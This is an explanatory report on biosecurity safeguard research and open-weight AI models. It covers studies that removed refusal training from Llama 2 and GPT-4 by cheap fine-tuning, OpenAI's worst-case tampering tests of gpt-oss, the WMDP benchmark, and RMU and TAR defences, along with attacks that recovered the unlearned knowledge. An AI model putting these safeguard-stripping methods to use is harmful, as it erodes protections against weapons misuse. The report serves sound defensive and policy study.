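# How far research on biosecurity and misuse safeguards depends on open-weight AI models

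## What are open weights, and what do safeguard researchers use them for?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Meta's Llama. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed-weight. Their developers keep the weights on servers they control, and outsiders can use the models only through an app or a programming interface.

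The distinction matters for biosecurity because some AI models might help people develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model can no longer see who uses it or for what. Yet researchers who design and test safeguards against this kind of misuse do much of their public work on open-weight models, because many of their experiments require access to the model's internals.

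### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, chess or virology is stored in the weights, so anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model without further help from the developer.

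Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer collects and cleans a very large body of text, then runs it through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, or on feedback about its answers, to teach it to follow instructions and to decline some of them.

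Fine-tuning costs less than pretraining, so a university group that could never pay to pretrain a model can often afford to fine-tune one that somebody else has pretrained. The same is true of a person who wants to undo a model's safeguards.

A developer usually sells access to a model without giving away the weights by offering an API (application programming interface). The customer's program sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the developer's machines, and the customer receives only the output.

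### Degrees of openness

Between a secret model and a fully public one lie several steps, which the *International AI Safety Report* sets out roughly as follows.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model to itself | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from one's own software | Claude 4 |
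| API access with fine-tuning | Also train the model further, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download, run, inspect and alter the model | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also repeat or change the training, within the licence | BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | OLMo |

People often call everything from the fifth row down "open source", which obscures a distinction that matters to researchers. Weights are the end product of training and do not reveal which documents the model was trained on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody can reproduce a model's training from its weights alone. That requires a fully open training stack, which includes the weights, the training data, the code and preferably the intermediate checkpoints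 (copies of the model saved during training).

Few developers go this far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open-source software. The exceptions come mostly from non-profit and community projects. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) names EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data.

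Licences vary too. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, and Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0, while Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to Llama. Courts have not tested many such custom terms, and a ban on harmful use does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

Developers protect a closed model in two places, one of which is the weights themselves. Refusal training fine-tunes a model to decline harmful requests, but doesn't remove the knowledge it would need to answer them. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so that the model never learns it.

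Other safeguards operate outside the model. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller programs, screen the user's prompt and the model's answer. The developer also checks who the customer is and monitors for patterns of abuse across many conversations, and can close an account, patch a weakness or withdraw the model.

This whole outer layer depends on requests passing through the developer's servers. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model on a private machine, the developer can't check accounts or monitor traffic. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch it off. The paper illustrates the loss of control with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to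 the earlier version after outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not do this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

Safeguards in the weights remain after download, but anyone who has the weights can remove them with further training. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to undo a safeguard or restore a missing capability. Casper and colleagues argue that, with enough data and training, it will succeed against any model. A defender can therefore only hope to make it burdensome. Tamper resistance is how much effort, data or money an attacker needs to succeed.

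The same research is relevant to closed models, because their weights could be stolen. A thief, like someone who downloads open weights, would face only the safeguards built into the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### What researchers need from a model

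How much access a safeguard study needs depends on its question, and three levels cover most of the field.

Some studies require only black-box access, which means researchers can send a model prompts and read its answers. For example, they can test whether a disguised request gets past the model's refusals. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks of this general kind on leading models. An API or even a chat window is enough for such work, although the developer's monitoring may interrupt it, and the developer may change the model between runs.

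A second group of studies has to inspect or change the weights, which requires white-box access. If a developer reports that a model has unlearned a body of virology, a prompt can show that the model no longer answers questions on it. To find out whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed, a researcher retrains the model briefly and checks whether the answers return. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, also needs white-box access, because an ordinary API does not expose those computations. Fine-tuning is a partial exception. Several demonstrations that it can remove safeguards used the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell, but the developer decides which data and methods to allow, and the researcher never sees the weights.

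The most demanding studies require training a model from scratch. To measure the effect of filtering pretraining data, researchers must remove the targeted documents, train a model on the rest and compare it with a model trained on everything. Casper and colleagues describe a filter for biological risk that used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run that followed. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, and researchers may discover a filter's mistakes only at the end of a long training run. Downloading a finished Qwen model would not help with this experiment, because the data must be filtered before the model is trained.

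A rule against publishing new weights would therefore affect the second group most directly. Prompt studies could continue through APIs. Training from scratch depends on open data and code, and on money for chips, but the rule would also stop these projects from publishing the models they produce.

### The dispute

Those who favour release argue that withholding weights deprives researchers of the material they need to build defences. Casper and colleagues, who take the risks of open weights seriously, say the publication of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and let red teams (testers who play the attacker) work with the same tools a real attacker would have. Both groups work in the field, and some of these advocates have a stake in the outcome. Z.ai,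 which co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, makes the open-weight GLM models, and Lambert helped to build OLMo.

Opponents of open release argue that it creates much of the danger this research tries to contain. They say tamper resistance is urgent mainly because developers give the weights to everyone and can't recall a model that turns out to be hazardous. In their view, research could continue without public release, either inside the companies or through structured access, which gives vetted researchers controlled use of a model. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some safety experts expect a ban on open-weight models. He opposes a ban because he thinks Chinese models would replace the American ones withdrawn. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September 2026.

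Neither camp disputes that outsiders can strip safeguards from released models or that some experiments need weights. They disagree about how many of those experiments need new and more capable weights, given that existing ones will remain in circulation whatever governments decide. They also disagree about whether controlled access would be wide enough to replace downloads, and about how to measure the harm. One approach looks at marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding little risk, can together increase it substantially.

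### Who supplies open models in late 2026

Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, giving researchers capable models to modify. Pythia, released in April 2023, is a suite of models in a range of sizes, designed for studying how behaviour changes with scale. Researchers can also examine how its models were trained.

Chinese developers have since taken over most of the first role. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, and by March 2026 it had 942 million to Llama's 476 million. The change is sharper among derivatives, the modified versions that users train and upload. Llama's share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, when Qwen's was 69%. Download counts are a crude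 measure because automated software repeatedly fetches small models, but counting derivatives comes closer to measuring what safeguard researchers do with a model.

Turnover is slower in scientific papers. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles to find which models they used. Among papers that used more than one model family, Llama appeared in 58.7% in 2024 and still in 41.3% in the first half of 2026. By then, Qwen had reached 62.1%, DeepSeek 26.2%, Google's Gemma 14.6%, gpt-oss 6.4% and Kimi 4.8%. Researchers keep using old models, perhaps because a new method is easiest to compare with earlier methods on the model where those were first tried.

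American companies still release open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Google and Nvidia continue to publish models, and Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Mistral remains the main European supplier. The Allen Institute has continued its fully open series, which now fills the role Pythia did, and released Olmo 3 in November 2025.

Estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones depend on the measure used. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a general capability index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 130 days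 in 2025, so the lag on this measure has gone up and down. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own index, estimated an average lag of four months for early 2026.

The lag also varies by subject. For hacking skills, Barry found a lag of 6-7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A general index is therefore only a rough guide to how an open model would perform in biology. All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed ones, and companies may have stronger models they haven't released.

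Most people download smaller models than the ones at the top of these rankings. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. Running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a small academic group can't do many experiments on them even when the weights are free.

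## What has removing safety training from open chat models shown policymakers?

Small research groups can afford to take an open chat model that declines harmful requests and train it until it stops declining. In autumn 2023, several teams did this to Llama 2-Chat, the version of Llama 2 that Meta had fine-tuned for conversation and taught to refuse. They found that anyone with the weights could undo refusal training for very little money, and people who want to restrict open weights have cited these studies ever since. The teams did not try to determine whether the models were dangerous once they stopped refusing.

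### The 2023 studies

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the refusals from models of up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Their largest altered model refused only about 1% of harmful requests and did as well as the original on two tests of general ability. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, reported the same result for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat model, also for less than $200. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, altered eight chat models of about 7 or 13 billion parameters from five organisations, and found that an hour on one GPU (the type of chip used to train models) was enough. By 2024 the cost had fallen below $2.50 for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, according to *Badllama 3* (2024).

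Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes the model's safety training and red-teaming at length, but Lermen and colleagues noted that it doesn't discuss what happens when someone retrains the model to undo the safety training. They recommended that developers test for this before deciding to release weights. Gade, Ladish and Lermen (2023) went further in *unRLHF*, a blog post on the project, saying their demonstration made "a case against open-sourcing model weights".

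Other researchers reached the same finding without open weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, though less severely. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, did the same to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at an estimated cost of under $245. The altered GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 95% of their test prompts, up from 7%.

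After Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, the company began to filter some harmful prompts. The filter still let through the researchers' training data, but OpenAI could keep improving it. Meta could not do the same for Llama 2, because people could download the weights and run the model themselves.

### How the finding entered policy

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI summarised the work by Qi and colleagues in a January 2024 brief for policymakers (Stanford HAI, 2024). The brief describes the problem as a risk of letting customers fine-tune any model, open or closed, and warns that no existing countermeasure is certain to work.

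Later reviews tied the finding more closely to open weights. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues write that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models. Many users will lack the skill or motive to remove them, they write, so their concern is with a smaller number of determined people. They also warn that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, a danger the 2023 studies did not cover.

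Toh and Jain (2026) draw the strongest conclusion in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Citing all five of the 2023 papers, they propose that regulators sort AI systems into three tiers, with the weights of the most capable tier unavailable for download. They argue that a developer tests one model before release, but the public ends up using thousands of untested, altered versions.

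Toh and Jain also write that removing safeguards is "far cheaper" when the weights are public, but the 2023 figures do not support this. The cheapest result that year was on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. The figures are hard to compare, because some include the cost of preparing training data and others don't, but they don't show a large price advantage for open weights. Toh and Jain's point that a closed model allows monitoring is better supported.

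### What a lost refusal proves

A model that has stopped refusing will attempt an answer, but the answer may be wrong or may repeat what a search engine would have found. Establishing a biological threat from the 2023 results would also require showing that the model contains dangerous knowledge and that people do better with it than without it. Anyone arguing against the release of a particular model must also show that releasing it would add risk beyond what already exists.

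The 2023 studies measured little of this. Lermen and colleagues detected refusals mainly by searching the answers for stock apologies, so a confident but wrong answer counted the same as an accurate one. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade how badly each answer broke Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies, on 330 requests in eleven categories of prohibited use. An answer can break such a policy without giving the user new information. Zhan and colleagues came closer, because an expert judged whether the answers were useful. They described one exchange about biological weapons in which they considered the altered GPT-4's reply useful, but did not compare it with web search results. The tests of general ability show that a model stays competent after it loses its refusals, but they don't measure its original knowledge of pathogens.

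Lermen and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that the scope for misusing the models of the time was limited, citing studies of biological risk by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, and based their argument on the more capable models they expected within a few years. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, citing a 2024 analysis by Kapoor and others.

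There is some evidence that the worry about later models was reasonable. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models of several sizes and found more dangerous capability in the larger ones. A regulator who sees only a low refusal rate after tampering therefore can't tell how dangerous the model is. The result is also a reason not to assume that later models will be as harmless as Llama 2 was.

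### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI measured the gpt-oss models' capabilities directly before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, even though a determined attacker would modify that version. They tried to build and test the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b they could, in biology and hacking.

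OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They altered one version of gpt-oss so that it almost never refused requests. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they trained another version, which could use a web browser, to score as highly as possible on biology tests. OpenAI did not release the altered models.

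For comparison, the team tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three leading open models of the time. They also tested a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, which does not refuse requests and so lets testers find out what the model can do. Some tests also had scores from human experts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold in its internal rules. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

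The four main biology tests used written questions. Most were harmless in themselves and stood in for dangerous skills, such as working out why an experiment has failed. The altered gpt-oss compared with the other models as follows.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, the kind rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
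| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about stages of a biological attack | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Higher, by a statistically significant margin |

The results also show that refusals are a poor guide to capability. On the long-answer questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Removing the refusals could not give the model abilities it lacked, so this test alone could make the altered version seem closer to an expert adviser than it is. On finding errors in protocols, it remained below the experts' 54% even after training aimed at that skill.

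SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Before release, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b to the High level and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On the first question, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that even OpenAI's own training methods had not raised the model that far, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On the second, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without moving the frontier much, and they write that this contributed to the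 decision to publish the weights.

This is much better evidence about danger than a refusal rate, but it has limits. The team did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. It may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because the training data was limited, the tools were simple, and nobody tried adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. The tests graded a model's answers, not the work of a novice using the model, so they measure capability, and any uplift has to be inferred. OpenAI, which wanted to launch the model, also set the threshold and ran most of the tests.

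The reassurance may also be temporary. In July 2025, a few weeks before the release, OpenAI began treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Which other developers run such tests

Casper and colleagues looked for similar tests elsewhere and found none. In October 2025 they took the organisations that had released a foundation model that year, picked the ten whose models had the most downloads on Hugging Face, and read the documentation for each one's most popular 2025 model family. These families included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

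Six of the ten developers reported selecting some training data for safety. The documentation for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 covered this in one to three sentences, while IBM's report on Granite 3.3 gave it a section. Some of the six described doing this for data used late in training but not for pretraining data. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what the model could do after tampering, and none of the ten developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may take precautions without reporting them. Even so, a government that relied on published documents in late 2025 would have had a worst-case estimate for only one of the ten model families.

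Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. Before release, it ran its own safety tests and a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities, and four outside organisations also tested the model, according to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). One of them, the research group FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

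Thinking Machines Lab, which developed Inkling, made more use of outsiders than OpenAI did but published less for others to check. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists scores for how well the model refuses harmful requests but gives only a conclusion for the biology findings, so readers can't see how close the altered model came to the limit.

The two companies also judged risk by different standards. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models and with a fixed threshold. Thinking Machines Lab mainly assessed whether Inkling would add to the risk from open models already available, though it also considered whether features such as image and audio input might make harmful abilities easier to use. A comparison with existing models becomes easier to pass each time a developer releases a stronger one. Wallace and colleagues recommended weighing absolute risk as well, because small increases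 from successive releases can accumulate.

Expectations for how developers test open models have risen faster than the testing they report. In November 2026, a framework by Tse and colleagues called worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release. Z.ai helped write the framework, although its report on GLM-4.5 the year before had mentioned no such tests. There is also no agreed way to run these tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it remains unclear how to estimate rigorously what a model might do after realistic tampering. Researchers outside the companies have tried to fill this gap with a common set of tampering tests, which they ran on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench* (2026). They could do so without asking the developers because the weights were public.

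### Evidence from the models in dispute

Thinking Machines Lab argues that researchers learned how shallow refusals are "only because" they could study open weights directly. This is fair for research on how a model represents refusal internally, but too strong for the basic finding that fine-tuning removes refusals, which Qi et al. and Zhan et al. also showed on closed models. Worst-case tests don't require public weights either, since OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab tested their own models before anyone else could download them.

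In each of those cases, however, a company controlled either the experiment or what the public learned from it. Zhan and colleagues could supply training data and choose how many times the model went through it, but OpenAI decided everything else. The 2023 teams that worked on Llama 2 had no such limits and could choose their own methods, repeat the work on other developers' models and publish results that embarrassed the model's developer. Most of the public evidence that critics now cite for restricting open weights came from experiments like these on weights that had already been released.

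## Why were unlearning and tamper-resistance methods developed on open models?

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so researchers hoped unlearning would give stronger protection. Developing an unlearning method requires changing a model, measuring what knowledge it has lost, checking that it still works, and repeating the process with different settings. Researchers outside AI companies could do this only on open-weight models, even though the best-known project in the field was intended for closed models.

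### The WMDP benchmark

That project produced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explained that AI companies' tests of dangerous knowledge were private and covered only a few scenarios, so other researchers had no common way to measure progress. The team included the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, and spent more than $200,000 on the questions.

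When the Center for AI Safety announced the benchmark in March 2024, it had 4,157 questions and came with an unlearning method called CUT. The later version has 3,668 questions and replaces CUT with a revised method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, lists 1,273 of those questions in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

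A public test of weapons knowledge could spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore asked about subjects close to the dangerous material, such as expert-level virology, and left the most dangerous material out. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers reviewed the whole set under US export rules.

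The team held back 122 sensitive biology questions and used them as a private test. The model they tried scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. They took this as evidence that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the private ones, though they warned that relying on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety.

Li and colleagues also supplied text for unlearning methods to work on. For biology, this text is the scientific papers from which they had drawn the questions. *SHRED* (2026) reports only a weak match between these papers and the answers. Many questions depend on knowledge from outside the collection. A model that lost only the knowledge in the supplied papers would therefore still score fairly well on the test. To bring the score down to a low level, an unlearning method has to suppress a wider area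 of biology.

### A method for closed models, tested on open ones

Li and colleagues presented unlearning as a promising approach for closed-model providers. A company would remove the dangerous knowledge before putting the model online, so that a user who got past the refusals still couldn't get that knowledge from the model. Approved virologists and security researchers could still use the original model under strict conditions.

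The team did not require RMU to survive fine-tuning because, when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the provider can apply unlearning again before the customer uses the result. Nobody can do that for a model on a private computer. Li and colleagues wrote that unlearning would stop people from misusing an open model as downloaded, but not from teaching it the subject again.

All the models they altered were nevertheless open-weight: Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model; Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI; and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B. API access was enough to test GPT-4 on the questions, but not to apply unlearning to it. GPT-4 answered about 82% of the biology questions in the first version correctly.

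### How RMU works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes the weights so that hazardous text produces activations the later layers can't use, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

The researcher first keeps an unchanged copy of the model, picks one layer, and draws a random vector, *u*, which stays the same throughout. Training then minimises a loss (a number that measures how far the model is from what the researcher wants) with two parts:

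forget loss = average of ‖new(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over the tokens *t* of hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖new(*t*) − old(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of benign text

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

Here new(*t*) is the activations at the chosen layer of the model being trained, and old(*t*) is those of the unchanged copy. The forget loss shrinks as the activations on hazardous text approach *c*·*u*, the random vector multiplied by a constant. Li and colleagues found that making these activations unusually large made it difficult for later layers to process them. The retain loss grows if activations on benign text drift from the original, and *α* sets the weight of this loss. Training adjusts only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory and makes the method practical on larger models.

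The team used Wikipedia articles as the benign text. They had also prepared a collection of ordinary biology papers, but RMU worked better when the benign text was quite different from the hazardous text, because the model tended to relearn the subject from similar text.

Zephyr-7B answered 63.7% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before RMU and 31.2% afterwards. Guessing gives 25% on four-choice questions, so these scores understate the change. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, Zephyr knew about 52% of the answers before unlearning and about 8% after, so RMU removed roughly 84% of the knowledge the test could detect. On MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, Zephyr's score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

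The overall MMLU score hides a loss that matters in biosecurity. In the first version of the experiments, CUT barely changed Zephyr's college biology score but lowered its virology score from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU also removed introductory virology knowledge, which people working on vaccines or outbreaks need as much as an attacker does.

### Training against simulated tampering

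Some of the same researchers then worked on protecting models after release, a problem RMU had left open. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates tampering attacks during training and aims to find weights from which an attacker will make little progress.

The researchers started from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it an ordinary safeguard that fine-tuning could undo. In each of 750 rounds, the training program simulated several attacks, each of which fine-tuned the model for 64 steps, adjusting the weights at each step based on a small batch of examples. The program then estimated how to change the weights from before the attacks so that the same attacks would be less effective. As in RMU, a second part of the loss kept the model close to its earlier behaviour on harmless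 text.

The choice of loss mattered a great deal. When the team trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. They got better results by training the model so that its next-word predictions on hazardous text would stay uncertain after an attack. This held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

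Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology safeguard against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The general score is for MMLU, excluding the subjects closest to the one removed.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | General score | Biology before attack | Biology after attack, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
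| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

RMU and TAR look similar until someone tampers with the model. After the attacks, the RMU version had regained most of its biology score, while the TAR version stayed much closer to guessing. But TAR also lowered the model's general score, by an average of 10.6 points across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and by 12.6 points in the biology experiment. The 12.6-point loss is about 30% of the undefended model's general score above the level of guessing. Few developers would accept such a loss in a product that has to compete with others.

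TAR was less effective at protecting Llama's refusal training. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time with TAR, compared with 73% for the ordinary model. The team also found that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not used in its training. They expected later work to fix this easily.

### What other teams found

Li and colleagues had already published some evidence against their own approach. They reported that fine-tuning restored cybersecurity knowledge that CUT had removed, and they suspected that RMU might hide knowledge more than erase it, because it changes only three layers. But two other kinds of attack had failed to recover the knowledge, so they described RMU as robust.

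They also released their code and the altered Zephyr model so that others could check the results. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that essentially all of the lost biology score could be recovered from that model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested unlearning methods mainly on Llama 3 8B. For every method tested, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts that were not in the retraining data. Che and colleagues, whose work Łucki and colleagues discuss, found that eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, were all vulnerable to some degree.

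These results showed that a model with a low WMDP score may still hold the tested knowledge in its weights, since facts came back after retraining that had not taught them. Łucki and colleagues also trained a version of Zephyr only to refuse the same questions, and several of their attacks recovered more knowledge from the RMU model than from the refusal-trained one. RMU did better on one test that looks for answers in the model's intermediate layers, but overall they saw little reason to consider unlearning a fundamentally stronger protection than refusal training.

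Methods built specifically to resist tampering had similar trouble. Casper and colleagues cite a second paper by Qi and colleagues, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), as evidence that a defence can withstand some forms of tampering and fail against others. The exchange seems to have been friendly, as a revised version of the TAR paper cites Qi and colleagues' paper and thanks five of its ten authors for useful discussions.

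Developers of defences often report that a model withstood training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best methods have lasted only several hundred training steps in independent tests. Part of this apparent gap may come from the different units, since a step usually uses many examples. At 32 examples per step, for instance, ten thousand examples would take about 300 steps.

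Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that the attacker needs suitable training data, and that nobody yet knows how much of an obstacle this is.

Defenders' results are also hard to compare. *TamperBench* attributes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" to researchers choosing different attacks, assuming different attackers and reporting different measures. Its own tests cover nine kinds of tampering. A team that designs both the defence and the attacks on it can easily miss a weakness.

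### Could outsiders have corrected the claims through an API?

Suppose that OpenAI had developed RMU, applied it to GPT-4 and announced that it had removed the model's knowledge of dangerous virology. Outsiders could have confirmed the low WMDP score through the API and tried to extract the knowledge with clever prompts. Doshi and Stickland tried such prompts on open models and, according to Łucki and colleagues, recovered a moderate amount of the unlearned knowledge. Łucki and colleagues recovered most of it using access to the models' internals. Prompts alone would therefore have raised doubts about the announcement, but OpenAI could have replied that the method mostly worked and left only a modest residue.

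A fine-tuning service would have allowed a stronger test. Deeb and Roger's experiment requires retraining the model and then querying it, and some closed providers sell both services. But the customer would have to upload training data about hazardous biology, which a responsible provider has good reason to block. If the attack failed, the reason might also be only that the service didn't offer the right training method.

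The correction also mattered for closed models. Li and colleagues had excluded fine-tuning from the threats RMU was meant to counter, but one of the attacks that Łucki and colleagues tried changed only the prompt. They needed the weights to find effective prompts, but the attack contradicted the claim that RMU would still protect a model whose refusals had failed. That protection was the main reason for a closed provider to use RMU.

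A company could have discovered all this itself or given a few outsiders access to the weights under contract, but it might not have published the result. With open models, the first independent corrections of RMU appeared about six months after the benchmark, and Qi and colleagues' paper appeared four months after TAR.

The corrections required only an ordinary open model of seven or eight billion parameters, rather than the newest or most capable weights, and either the altered version or the code to make one. A developer that released a powerful model but kept its unlearning method secret would have given critics less to work with than Li and colleagues did.

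### Unlearning and tamper resistance in 2026

Researchers have since built the early criticism into their own tests. *RepSelect* (2026), for example, introduces an unlearning method and evaluates it with a version of Deeb and Roger's procedure, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on different ones. The test uses 189 suitable questions from the WMDP biology set.

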